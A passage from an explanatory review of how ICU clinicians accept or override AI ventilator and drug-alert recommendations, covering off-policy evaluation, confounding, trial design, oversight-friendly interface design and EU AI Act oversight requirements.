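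Opinions about future tools are still harder to interpret. In Theilen and colleagues' survey, 94.7% of respondents were willing to use AI decision support. The invitation reached almost 39,000 email addresses, and the researchers also advertised the survey online and at a conference. Even if all 510 respondents came from the email list, they were only 1.3% of it, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to take part. Only 23 respondents were not physicians, so the survey provides almost no evidence about the views of nurses or respiratory therapists.

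Much of that willingness was also conditional. In the same survey, 68.4% said they would refuse to use a system if they could not transparently reproduce how it reached its advice, a requirement that many machine-learning models would not meet. At least 63% of respondents must therefore have said both that they would use AI and that they would refuse such a system.

Clinicians' answers can also depend on how researchers ask. In Darla and colleagues' survey, 75% of clinicians trusted AI for a stable patient on an ordinary ward, but only 44% did for a critically ill patient in the ICU. When five of the interviewed clinicians discussed a specific patient with septic shock, they were sceptical of AI for routine steps such as the first dose of fluid, but more open to it for harder decisions such as choosing a vasopressor. Five people are too few to disprove the survey result, but their answers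 suggest that clinicians may trust AI less with very sick patients and still want its help most when they are unsure what to do.

Preferences about explanations are an equally poor guide to how clinicians use them. In *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*, Xian and colleagues (2026) showed 206 clinicians three charts explaining a prediction that a patient would soon need a breathing tube. About 55% preferred a heatmap that showed both the patient's measurements and their influence on the prediction. But clinicians answered only 76% of comprehension questions about the heatmap correctly, compared with 90% or more for the other two charts. The study did not test whether any of the charts improved decisions.

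All four physicians who tried the IntelliLung mock-up found it easy to understand the AI's reasoning when it was presented as a simple "if-then" rule, but they thought this explanation unsuitable for clinical work because it could create a false sense of security. The nurses understood a chart of the measurements that influenced the AI but doubted that they would use it. These judgments may be sound, but the participants made them without treating a patient or deciding whether to follow a real recommendation. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' opinions of an explanation may not match its influence on their decisions. Nagendran and colleagues had already found no relation between the two among doctors prescribing for sepsis.

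In that experiment, seeing the AI's doses also changed what doctors prescribed, which suggests that clinicians sometimes follow AI even when they don't already agree with it. The London interviewees may have been unusually cautious, or may have underestimated how much a number on the screen would affect them.

Stated acceptance can be close to acceptance at the bedside. It was 80% in the survey of children's intensive care physicians, and bedside acceptance in the REDvent pilot was 76%. The software and patients were different, so the match may be a coincidence. But the physicians in the survey judged specific recommendations for specific patients, which is much closer to the real decision than saying whether they would be willing to use AI.

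The reasons clinicians give after an override may also be inaccurate or incomplete. A therapist who has to choose one from a menu may pick the first plausible entry, and someone interviewed months later may remember a dramatic case and forget the routine ones. "The patient couldn't tolerate it" is also easier to say to a colleague than "I was busy" or "I don't like this system". Clinicians who never opened the recommendation have no reason for overriding it.

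Researchers could check many of these reasons against the patient's record. A reason would be doubtful if the matching pattern below were absent, although finding the pattern would not prove that the reason was sincere.

| Stated reason | What the record should show if it is true |
|---|---|
| The patient fights the ventilator on small breaths | More refusals in patients with signs of poor coordination with the ventilator |
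| The data look wrong | A repeat measurement or a corrected entry soon afterwards |
| Acting takes too long | More unanswered recommendations at the busiest hours |
| I am not allowed to make the change | The same change later, after a call or a ward round |
| The goal is wrong | The same clinician refusing similar advice for very different patients |

The Intermountain protocols require therapists to record a reason whenever they reject an instruction. These reasons are kept in the same electronic record as the blood gases and ventilator settings, but Knighton, Kean and colleagues did not report them or compare them with what therapists said in the interviews.

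## Whether the declined recommendations were right

A high override rate is a failure only if patients would have done better on the recommended treatment. Neither the rate nor clinicians' stated reasons can show this, because a clinician can give an honest reason for a wrong decision, or may dismiss a harmful recommendation merely out of irritation. Researchers have investigated the question by asking experts to review patients' charts, estimating from old records how patients would have fared under a system's advice, and randomising patients to care with or without the system.

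### Expert review of overridden drug alerts

The most extensive chart reviews are of drug alerts. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, two clinical pharmacists independently reviewed 2,448 alerts that staff in six ICUs had overridden between July 2016 and April 2017, and judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. The alerts warned about allergies, interactions between drugs, high doses, and drugs that are risky for older patients or people with poor kidney function. The pharmacists used criteria written in advance for each type of alert and agreed with each other 92% of the time.

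Reviewers who did not know these grades then looked for harm from the drugs. They found 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The sixfold difference remained after adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness. But only four of the 56 events were definitely due to the drug. At least 36 were ECG changes that signal a risk of dangerous heart rhythms.

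The two rates seem to count only the 1,636 overrides after which the patient received the drug. If so, about 43 of the 56 events followed appropriate overrides, because these were far more common than inappropriate ones. An appropriate override was therefore reasonable but still carried risk, and preventing every inappropriate override would have avoided at most about 13 events.

A higher override rate did not mean that more of the overrides were inappropriate. Staff overrode 97% of the kidney alerts, but about half of the overridden alerts that the pharmacists reviewed concerned electrolytes such as potassium and were clinically insignificant. Staff overrode only 2.3% of the alerts about drugs for older patients, yet the pharmacists judged 18 of those 21 overrides inappropriate. That is a small number of overrides, but a hospital that reviewed its alerts in order of override rate, highest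 first, would have started with the kidney alerts and reached these last.

Two other reviews of ICU alerts also found that most overrides were appropriate. PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides*, a summary on a US government patient-safety site, reports that reviewers judged almost 90% of overrides of maximum-dose alerts appropriate. Insulin was the drug most often involved. PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises an earlier study by Wong, Amato and colleagues of more than 47,000 overridden alerts. The great majority of those overrides were appropriate, and harm was more likely when the override was inappropriate.

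These figures depend on the quality of the alerts as much as on the clinicians' judgment. The Boston hospital had recently replaced its own record system with a commercial one that produced about five times as many alerts and lacked the old system's local adjustments. Even clinicians who dismissed nearly every alert could therefore have had a high rate of appropriate overrides. The pharmacists also graded only about a ninth of the overrides in these categories, chosen partly for their clinical importance, so the 81.6% may not hold for the rest.

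### Why ventilator overrides are harder to grade

A patient's chart usually contains the information needed to judge whether a drug alert was right. If an alert warns of a penicillin allergy but the patient took penicillin last year without a reaction, two pharmacists will probably agree that the override was sound. If the patient then develops a rash, the pharmacists can connect it to the drug.

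Reviewers can rarely judge ventilator advice so clearly. Most would fault a clinician who kept a patient on a tidal volume of 10 mL/kg with a plateau pressure of 34 cmH2O and no acidosis. They would be much less likely to agree about a clinician who kept PEEP at 10 instead of raising it to 12. Volkers notes in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation* that the best settings for an individual are often unknown. Harm is also hard to trace, because lung injury from large breaths can look like the disease that put the patient on the ventilator.

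Reviewers could still grade the clear cases and mark the rest as matters of judgment. For a fair review, they would need to compare two options without knowing which came from the software or whether the patient lived. Neither Beacon trial reported such a review, so nobody knows what share of the declined advice was good.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has used

Developers of reinforcement learning systems have tried to judge recommendations by patients' outcomes instead of expert opinion. A *policy* is the rule that picks a treatment for each patient state. Developers cannot see what would have happened under a new policy, but some past patients received roughly the treatment it would have chosen. *Weighted importance sampling* estimates the policy's results by giving those patients more weight.

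Volkers sets out the calculation. For each decision in a patient's stay, divide the probability that the policy would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that clinicians would choose it. Multiply these ratios together to get a single number for the patient, ρ. Each patient's weight, w, is that patient's share of the total, and the policy's estimated value, V, is the weighted average of the outcomes, R:

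wᵢ = ρᵢ / (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₙ)

V = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

Suppose ten past patients each had four decisions between two ventilator settings. Clinicians chose each setting half the time, while the new policy would choose its preferred setting 90% of the time. Each match with the policy's preference multiplies the patient's number by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A patient whose care matched at all four decisions gets 1.8⁴, or about 10.5.

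| Matching decisions | Patients | Survivors | ρ for each patient | Weight of each patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 10.5 | 44.2% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.17 | 4.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.06% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0016 | Under 0.01% |

Six of the ten patients survived under their clinicians' care. The policy's estimated survival rate is 94%, an apparent gain of 34 percentage points. But two patients account for 88% of the weight in that estimate. If one of them had died, both the estimate and the survival rate under the clinicians would have been 50%.

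A common warning sign is a low *effective sample size*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 2.5, so the ten patients provide roughly as much information as two or three patients treated under the policy itself.

Real datasets have the same problem. Volkers trained policies to choose the driving pressure for ventilated patients, using records of 7,281 people. One policy scored well on 1,457 test patients, but two of them accounted for 71% of its estimated value. Its preferred setting matched the clinicians' in only 17% of patient states. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) cites another evaluation in which 2,531 ICU admissions gave an effective sample size of 3.33.

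Longer stays make this worse, because each extra decision adds another ratio to the product. The probabilities of the clinicians' choices are also estimates, which adds further error. Volkers's models predicted the clinicians' choice correctly about 61% of the time when given the previous setting and about 30% of the time without it. Some earlier studies had left the previous setting out.

Reporting the best of many trained policies can also mislead. Volkers repeated the training 40 times with different random divisions of the patients, and nearly half of the policies showed no improvement over clinicians. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) warn that earlier studies in this field often used strategies that could produce overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations.

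Developers can make the estimate more reliable by training a policy to stay close to what clinicians already do. When Volkers did this, more patients contributed to the result, but no policy consistently beat the clinicians on new patients. Overrides are hard to judge from old records because clinicians are most likely to decline advice to do something they rarely do, and the records contain few patients who received that treatment.

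### Two policies with opposite advice

Two older ventilator systems show that a good score on past records is weak evidence that a recommendation is right. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* introduced VentAI in 2021. VentAI scored 83.3 on its main dataset, compared with 51.1 for physicians' care, and chose tidal volumes of 5 to 7.5 mL/kg about three times as often as physicians did. In 2024, *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, described a policy that also outscored physicians but chose high tidal volumes and low PEEP more often than they did. A clinician who followed both systems would have to change the tidal volume in opposite directions for many patients.

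Liu and colleagues estimated that 12.1% of patients in one American database would have died in hospital under their policy for choosing ventilator settings, compared with 14.3% under physicians' care. However, they also report that 18.2% of the patients they took from that database died. The 3.9-point difference between the estimated and reported death rates under physicians' care is larger than the policy's estimated benefit of 2.2 points. By the same method, they estimated that 15.2% would have died with randomly chosen settings, only 0.9 points more than under physicians' care. It is hard to believe that random settings would do so little harm, so the method was probably not sensitive enough to rank the policies.

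### VentPilot and the patients who are easier to treat

A newer system, VentPilot, has produced more striking results. It uses reinforcement learning to recommend ventilator settings and takes account of intensive care specialists' preferences. Researchers from Seoul National University Hospital, Mayo Clinic, Weill Cornell and NYU published the study in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on October 1, 2026. Azra Bihorac, whose group works on similar methods, discusses it in the essay *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026).

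The study used records of 4,296 adults. The researchers developed the system on 3,002 of them, then tested it on another 283 in Seoul and 1,011 at Mayo Clinic. They compared ventilator-free days between patients whose care was more like VentPilot's recommendations and patients whose care was less like them. Ventilator-free days are usually days alive and off the ventilator within a fixed period, such as 28 days. In a weighted comparison, closer agreement was associated with 5.0 more of these days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo Clinic.

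None of these patients' clinicians had seen VentPilot's advice, so they had not overridden it. Patients did better when their care happened to resemble the recommendations, but the study does not show that the resemblance was the reason.

The main alternative explanation is *confounding*, in which something else affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose a system tends to recommend low oxygen and small breaths. Clinicians can use those settings in patients with mild lung disease, who would recover quickly anyway. Patients with severe disease may need more aggressive settings to keep enough oxygen in the blood, as Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2024) point out in *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*. Clinicians would then agree with the system least often when treating the sickest patients, who would also have the worst outcomes.

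Confounding alone could produce a difference as large as the one in Seoul. In a hypothetical example, patients with mild disease have 20 ventilator-free days and patients with severe disease have 10, whatever settings they receive.

| | Care matched the advice | Care did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with mild disease | 75 | 25 |
| Patients with severe disease | 25 | 75 |
| Average ventilator-free days | 17.5 | 12.5 |

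Patients whose care matched the advice have 5.0 more ventilator-free days, although the advice had no effect on anyone. If the record identified every patient with severe disease, researchers could compare patients with equally severe disease, and the difference would disappear. But a blood gas result may not show how hard a patient is working to breathe or how much mucus is in the airway. Bihorac likewise points out that a clinician may have chosen a setting because of a change that the data captured poorly.

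Recovery can also cause clinicians and the system to agree. When a patient improves, clinicians lower the FiO2 and the pressure support, as a sensible system would recommend. Over a week, patients who improve will have more decisions that match the recommendations than those who do not, even if everyone started equally ill.

Finding the association at a second hospital makes it less likely that VentPilot had merely learned the habits of one ICU. It does little to rule out confounding, because mild cases are easier to treat at both hospitals. The size of the difference is another reason for caution, because early use of REDvent brought forward a successful breathing test by only about a day in a randomised trial, and the English trial of Beacon did not find that it shortened ventilation.

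VentPilot also scored higher than clinicians on another measure, *fitted Q-evaluation*. This method trains a second model to predict the total future reward if VentPilot made every decision from a given point on. Its estimates do not depend on a few heavily weighted patients, but where few patients received the recommended setting, the model has to extrapolate from patients who received other settings.

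Estimates from fitted Q-evaluation can also reflect patients' prognosis rather than the effect of treatment. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tested a reinforcement learning policy for blood-thinning drugs on the records of 44,894 stroke patients. At first the policy appeared to outperform the doctors by 0.0101 on the study's reward scale (p = 0.0002). After Rhee adjusted the reward for how ill each patient had been at the start, the advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.29). VentPilot's evaluation may not have this problem, but a favourable score from this method cannot rule it out.

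Other studies of breathing support also look at whether treatment agreed with a model. In *Comparing high-flow nasal cannula and non-invasive ventilation in critical care*, patients whose first treatment matched a model's choice between the two were less likely to need a breathing tube. The researchers adjusted for severity and other illnesses, but they still did not claim that following the model's choice caused the difference.

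*Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* is the protocol for an international study whose main outcome is the share of time that ventilator settings match the IntelliLung system's recommendations. Researchers will collect the data during care, which should leave fewer gaps than old records do. However, a high match rate would mainly show that the system resembles current practice, and a low one could mean that either the system or the clinicians were wrong.

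Simulation can supply the missing comparison, because the same virtual patient can receive both the recommended treatment and the clinician's choice. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use simulated patients to check ventilator policies learned from records. This can expose dangerous settings before anyone uses them. But a virtual patient responds only as its equations allow, so simulation cannot show whether a clinician was right to decline a recommendation because of something the equations leave out.

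### What a randomised trial measures

Randomisation deals with confounding because chance decides which patients' clinicians can see the advice. But such a trial tests the software and its users together, so it could show no benefit either because clinicians ignored excellent advice or because they followed useless advice.

Suppose following a system's advice would cut mortality from 40% to 30%. If clinicians follow it for half of the patients and treat the rest as usual, mortality falls to 35%, so a trial would show a benefit of about 5 percentage points instead of 10.

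That arithmetic depends on several assumptions:

- Patients whose clinicians follow the advice would benefit as much from it as the others.
- Declined advice has no effect, good or bad.
- Clinicians in the comparison group never give the recommended treatment by themselves.
- Each patient's care either follows the advice or does not, with nothing in between.

The third assumption is often badly wrong. In DeVENT, staff changed the oxygen settings about as often without Beacon's advice as with it. If half of the patients with access to the advice receive the recommended treatment, but 30% of the comparison group also receive it, the advice changes treatment for only 20% of patients. The expected benefit is then 0.2 × 10, or 2 points.

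Detecting smaller differences takes far larger trials. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 40% to 30%, researchers need about 350 patients in each group. For a fall to 35% they need nearly 1,500, and for a fall to 38% about 9,300. DeVENT had 95 patients in total, and staff followed its advice about 60% of the time. Its failure to show a benefit is therefore weak evidence about what the advice would do if staff always followed it.

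Researchers can try to undo the dilution by dividing the trial's result by the difference in uptake between groups. A 5-point benefit at 50% uptake becomes 10 points if nobody in the comparison group received the treatment. The uncertainty grows in proportion, so a confidence interval from 1 point of harm to 11 points of benefit becomes 2 points of harm to 22 of benefit. The calculation also assumes that declined advice has no effect, which may be false if an alert distracts staff or prompts them to re-examine the patient. Comparing patients whose clinicians followed the advice with those whose clinicians declined it would reintroduce the confounding that randomisation removed.

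The first assumption in the list matters most for judging overrides because it amounts to assuming that clinicians choose at random which advice to follow. Suppose that half of a system's recommendations would improve a patient's chance of survival by 20 percentage points and the other half would reduce it by 10. In each row below, clinicians follow half of the advice.

| Advice that clinicians follow | Average effect on survival |
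|---|---|
| 80% of the good and 20% of the bad | 7 points better |
| 50% of each | 2.5 points better |
| 20% of the good and 80% of the bad | 2 points worse |

Following every recommendation would give an average gain of 5 points. Clinicians in the first row gain more than that by overriding half of the recommendations. Those in the third row gain less, so they would do better to follow them all.

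A trial could test whether clinicians were right to decline recommendations by comparing usual care, advice that clinicians are free to decline, and advice that they must follow unless it seems dangerous. Liu and colleagues propose something similar: testing their policy both as advice and under strict implementation. If patients did better under the strict version than with optional advice, clinicians' freedom to decline was harming them; if they did worse, the overrides were protecting them. The insulin trial in children's ICUs could not make this comparison because it had no group in which staff could treat the advice as optional.

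### Rejecting good advice or filtering out bad

The evidence that clinicians filter out bad advice is strongest for drug alerts, where reviewers approved about four in five overrides. In experiments on sepsis treatment, physicians stopped most unsafe recommendations and did better than they would have by always following a weak model. For ventilation, VentAI and the 2024 policy conflict, so at least one of them must often have recommended the wrong change, and clinicians would have been right to decline it.

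There is also good evidence that clinicians reject sound advice. Physicians in the London simulation stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, and the inappropriate overrides in Boston were associated with more harm. The most worrying ventilation case is the Intermountain alert, where staff followed only 16% of the recommendations to reduce tidal volume, though some of those refusals may have been right.

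There is almost no evidence on whether declined sedation recommendations were right. The monitor in the Scottish trial improved sedation ratings but also increased adverse events, so a nurse who declined to lower a dose could have left the patient too deeply sedated or prevented an injury. The trial did not examine individual decisions closely enough to tell which.

Refusals to reduce tidal volume probably matter far more than refusals to lower FiO2 slightly. Intermountain's alert log contains about 200 recommendations to reduce tidal volume that staff did not follow in patients already on the protocol. Two experts could grade that many charts in a few weeks.

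## Designing oversight that clinicians will use

Oversight of a decision support system has two aims. Staff should engage with the recommendations, so that good ones reach the patient, and catch the bad ones. A feature that serves one aim can easily undermine the other. For example, if therapists can accept ventilator advice with one tap but have to pick a reason and type a sentence to decline it, acceptance will probably rise, partly because tired therapists will accept advice they doubt.

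A feature that helps staff catch errors can also discourage them from using the system. Physicians in the London simulation seemed to recognise unsafe advice mainly by comparing it with a plan they had already made. A hospital might therefore require clinicians to enter their own plan before the software shows its recommendation. That would probably catch more errors, but a therapist who had to do it at every ventilator check might stop opening the recommendations.

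Cutting the number of alerts involves a similar trade-off. Staff may pay more attention to each alert if there are fewer, but they may also miss problems that trigger no alert. The FDA (2026), the US regulator of medical devices, says automation bias can lead people to follow incorrect advice or to fail to act because no prompt appeared. The Intermountain detector, for instance, missed some patients with ARDS, and a clinician who relied on it might not have looked for them.

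### Design choices and the evidence for them

The evidence for most design choices is indirect. INPUT, the Pennsylvania trial, tested prompting clinicians to give a reason and found no reliable rise in adherence. Apart from INPUT, no trial of ventilator or sedation advice appears to have varied one of the choices below while keeping the rest of the system the same.

| Design choice | Best support so far |
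|---|---|
| Send the advice to the person who can act | Observation, with mixed results |
| Time it to an existing decision | Observation |
| Let staff accept one setting and decline another | Experiments with written cases |
| Show what the system does not know | Opinion, and reactions to a mock-up |
| Limit repeats | Observation |
| Record the reason in one step | Observation of records that failed |
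| Make senior help easy to call | One simulation, which measured requests for help |

Who should receive a recommendation may depend on the setting. European nurses, for example, lower FiO2 on their own far more often than they raise PEEP, so if a system sent them all its advice, the PEEP advice would often be delayed. In the English trial, bedside nurses could usually act on Beacon's advice, and staff followed most of it. Staff followed little of the Intermountain advice on tidal volume, which went to physicians although therapists ran the ventilators. But those studies differed in many other ways, and in the insulin trial nurses' authority made almost no difference to compliance. Whoever receives the advice, other staff should be able to see it and flag problems, because a nurse who isn't allowed to change the PEEP could be the first to notice that a sensor has slipped.

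**Timing of advice.** The insulin program gave its instruction when the nurse was already about to decide on a dose. For ventilators, the obvious equivalents are the therapist's regular check and the arrival of a blood gas result. *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care* (Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers need to understand users' workflows and should present information so that it takes as little mental effort as possible to use. This is expert opinion rather than evidence from a test, though the failure of the 9:00 prompts for awakening trials supports it. Advice about an immediately dangerous setting should not wait for the next check.

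Half the participants in the sepsis think-aloud study used part of the advice, and physicians in the larger experiment did better than they would have by always following a weak model. Separate buttons for each ventilator setting would let clinicians accept part of a recommendation at the bedside. But the settings depend on each other, so a change that is sound as part of a pair can be a poor one on its own. The software should therefore recalculate the rest of its advice after a clinician declines one setting.

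A warning that a patient's height is only an estimate gives staff something to check, which a list of the measurements that influenced a recommendation often does not. The physicians and nurses who saw the IntelliLung mock-up liked its warning about unusual inputs, but nobody has tested whether such warnings change decisions. The FDA recommends that developers show when data are missing, corrupted or unexpected, and that they put the most relevant details first to avoid information overload.

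Staff at one hospital accepted drug alerts more readily after a redesign reduced how many they received, and Intermountain therapists complained about having to reject the same instruction at successive checks. Silencing a rejected instruction for a fixed period is the simplest remedy, but the patient's condition may change during that time. It would be safer for the instruction to return early if a relevant measurement crosses a set limit.

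Staff in the insulin trial mostly chose "Other" as their reason for declining a recommendation, and the awakening-trial software led staff to enter a contraindication when they only wanted to wait. A better screen would offer "later" and "disagree" as separate answers, each with a few specific reasons. The software can record automatically that nobody opened a recommendation. Accepting should take as many taps as declining, so that neither is more convenient. Li and colleagues designed their system to keep traceable evidence for each proposal, which would let a reviewer see the data behind it.

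In the London simulation, no senior colleague was there to advise physicians who wanted a second opinion, so the study could not show whether the advice would have been right. A button for calling a senior doctor is also of little use at night if that doctor is busy elsewhere.

Hospitals could produce better evidence themselves. Pinsky and colleagues favour pragmatic randomised trials, which take place in ordinary care, over before-and-after comparisons. A hospital about to change its response screen could give the new version to half its units first, at little extra cost.

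### A recommendation to lower tidal volume, from trigger to review

In a hypothetical example, a woman with ARDS is in a unit where a respiratory therapist can adjust the ventilator under a physician's order. She receives 18 breaths of 450 mL a minute, and her plateau pressure is 34 cmH2O. Her recorded height is an estimated 168 cm, which implies a predicted body weight of 59.7 kg and a tidal volume of 7.5 mL/kg.

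A blood gas result arrives at 14:00 and triggers a rule to reduce the tidal volume by 1 mL/kg if plateau pressure is above 30. The recommendation, with a warning that nobody has measured the patient's height, goes to the therapist, who is due to check the ventilator anyway. The therapist measures the patient at 160 cm, which gives a predicted weight of 52.4 kg and means she has actually been receiving 8.6 mL/kg. The software recalculates and recommends 400 mL at 21 breaths a minute.

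The higher rate compensates for the smaller breaths. If her dead space is 115 mL, both her current settings and the recommended ones move about 6.0 litres a minute through the rest of the lung. If the therapist accepted the smaller breaths but left the rate at 18, the flow would fall 15%, to 5.1 litres a minute, and carbon dioxide would build up. The therapist might be willing to accept that, but the screen should show the prediction first. In this case, the therapist accepts both changes.

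At 16:00, the plateau pressure is still 32, and the software recommends 350 mL at 26 breaths a minute. The patient is now coughing and straining against the ventilator. The therapist wants someone to review the patient's pain relief and sedation before the breath size is reduced again, so the therapist chooses "later" and calls the senior physician from the same screen. The software does not prompt again until 18:00 unless the plateau pressure rises.

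By 18:00, the patient is calm, but her kidneys are failing and her blood pH has dropped to 7.18, below the minimum of 7.20 that the Dutch and Spanish trial allows even in its permissive group. The physician doubts that faster breathing would fully make up for smaller breaths and declines the change.

| Time of response | Response | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:11 | Therapist accepts both changes | Followed; height corrected |
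| 16:05 | Therapist chooses "later" | Deferred to 18:00; patient straining; physician called |
| 18:10 | Physician declines | Disagreed; acidosis |

A log that counted only changes made within two hours would show that staff followed one of three recommendations, but not that the other two were for the same step or that one response was a delay.

A week later, two reviewers look at the 18:10 decision. They see the patient's data up to that time and two options, 350 mL at 26 breaths a minute and 400 mL at 21, without knowing which came from the software or whether the patient survived. They agree that staying at 400 mL was reasonable. They then read the rest of the record and find that her pH had recovered to 7.27 by 22:00, but the software did not repeat its advice until morning because a physician had declined it. The problem was the rule limiting repeats, which the hospital could change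 so that the advice returns once the physician's recorded reason for declining it no longer applies.

### What to measure alongside acceptance

Acceptance rate is a tempting target because hospitals can easily calculate it from a log. Suppose two units each receive 900 good recommendations and 100 bad ones.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations followed | 810 | 882 |
| Bad recommendations followed | 20 | 98 |
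| Acceptance rate | 83% | 98% |

Unit B meets a 90% target and Unit A misses it, although Unit B's staff follow almost five times as many bad recommendations. Unit A can reach the target by following 70 of the 170 recommendations it now declines. If its staff pick those 70 at random, about 37 will be good and 33 bad, raising the number of bad recommendations they follow from 20 to 53. The target would therefore reward automation bias, even if every manager wanted to prevent it.

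To detect this, the hospital needs to know how many harmful recommendations staff followed and how many good ones they declined. Reviewers can estimate both by grading random samples of followed and declined recommendations. Harmful recommendations that staff followed will be hard to find this way because they are rare. In Unit A, they make up only 2.4% of the recommendations followed, so a review of 100 charts would find two or three. Reviewers could find more by also checking cases where staff soon undid a change or the patient deteriorated, but they should not use those extra cases to calculate a rate. A simulation with deliberately bad advice would also help, without putting patients at risk.

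Reviewers should also check some patients for whom the software recommended nothing, because acceptance rates and the two samples of responses leave these patients out.

The hospital should measure staff time separately for each profession, because a system can save physicians time while adding to therapists' documentation, as some Intermountain staff described. It should count the minutes staff spend responding to the system's advice and any extra tests or calls that result. If acceptance rises but therapists lose their breaks, the improvement may not last.

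Results can also differ greatly between sites and patient groups. Pinsky and colleagues write that hospitals must measure how performance varies with setting, patient mix and time, and evaluate fairness before they introduce a model. They warn that models trained on records of unequal care can perpetuate the inequality. Ventilation is a plausible example, because women in the New York study were much less likely than men to receive lung-protective breaths. A model that learned to stay close to past practice could keep recommending larger breaths for women, and staff used to them might readily accept the advice.

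Small samples can make comparisons between units misleading. If reviewers grade 20 declined recommendations in one unit and judge half of them appropriate, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 28% to 72%. If a hospital ranked its units every month on samples this small, the rankings would mostly reflect chance.

### IntelliLung and language-model checks

In *IntelliLung*, Huhle, Koch and colleagues describe software that uses several of these ideas. On the hospital's own computers, it gathers data from the ventilator and monitors and summarises the patient's state every hour. It then recommends a ventilator mode and coordinated changes to the main settings. The advice appears within the unit's existing workflow. Clinicians can explicitly accept or reject each suggestion, and the software cannot change the ventilator settings on its own.

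The hourly summary should suit ventilation better than the AI Clinician's four-hour steps, though a patient can deteriorate in much less than an hour. Earlier models also reduced every setting to a few levels, which is why the AI Clinician recommended strangely small amounts of fluid. The team's reinforcement learning paper, *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025), addresses this with a model that handles both settings chosen from a list, such as the mode, and settings that can take any value within a range, such as a pressure.

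An accept or reject button will give better data than guessing clinicians' responses from the ventilator settings. Some recommendations will still go unanswered, and the hospital will need to know whether staff deferred them or never saw them. Huhle and colleagues demonstrate the system on replayed patient courses, so their work does not yet show how staff respond during a shift.

Another approach is to have a language model check a ventilator system's advice before a clinician sees it. Schmid and colleagues tested this on the records of 11,228 patients from their first 24 hours on a ventilator. They gave GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, both now old models, each patient's data and the tidal volume that an earlier AI system had recommended. They asked the models to revise this recommendation in line with lung-protective guidelines, including the use of 6 mL/kg.

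| Median | Tidal volume (mL/kg) | Air moved per minute (L) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual care | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| Ventilator AI | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| After GPT-4o's revision | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| After Llama 4's revision | 6.0 | 9.2 |

These medians look reasonable, but the prompt had named the 6 mL/kg target. At least half of Llama 4's answers were 6.0 after rounding, which a one-line rule could also have produced. Judgment mattered more for patients with acidic blood (a pH of 7.2), for whom a clinician might accept larger breaths. For these patients, GPT-4o's median increase in tidal volume was 0.15 mL/kg, and Llama 4's was 5.3. The second figure is alarming unless it is a misprint, because even a patient who started at 4 mL/kg, the bottom of the guideline range, would end up at 9.3, well above the top.

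GPT-4o's revisions also have a less obvious drawback. For a patient with a predicted weight of 70 kg and a dead space of 150 mL, replacing the ventilator AI's median values with GPT-4o's would reduce the air reaching the gas-exchanging parts of the lung from about 6.3 to 5.5 litres a minute, so the patient would retain more carbon dioxide.

Schmid and colleagues conclude that the models' tidal volumes were reasonable on average and call for analysis of outliers. A safety check has to work for those outliers. The study did not test whether the models could catch advice known to be harmful, and no clinicians saw the revisions. Clinicians using such a check might also trust the advice more because a second program had approved it, even when both programs had made the same mistake. Newer models may well do better, but a fixed upper limit on tidal volume would still be a sensible safeguard.

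### Requirements in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that generally includes AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, says that people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider has to supply it in a way that enables the people responsible to:

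- understand its capacities and limitations, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state.

Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. Separately, Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

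None of this applies to medical devices until 2 August 2028, the date set by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A system already on the market by then will come under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities, which could include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The regulation's list of AI types includes expert systems and systems that search for the best option, so the Act could apply to some of the older approaches to ventilator advice as well as to machine learning.

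The rules may change again before 2028. The regulation already lets the European Commission limit duties that duplicate equally protective device law. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The AI Act lists products in two sections, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 14 does not apply directly to those in Section B. Medical devices are now in Section A. If lawmakers moved them to Section B, any duty of human oversight would have to come through device law.

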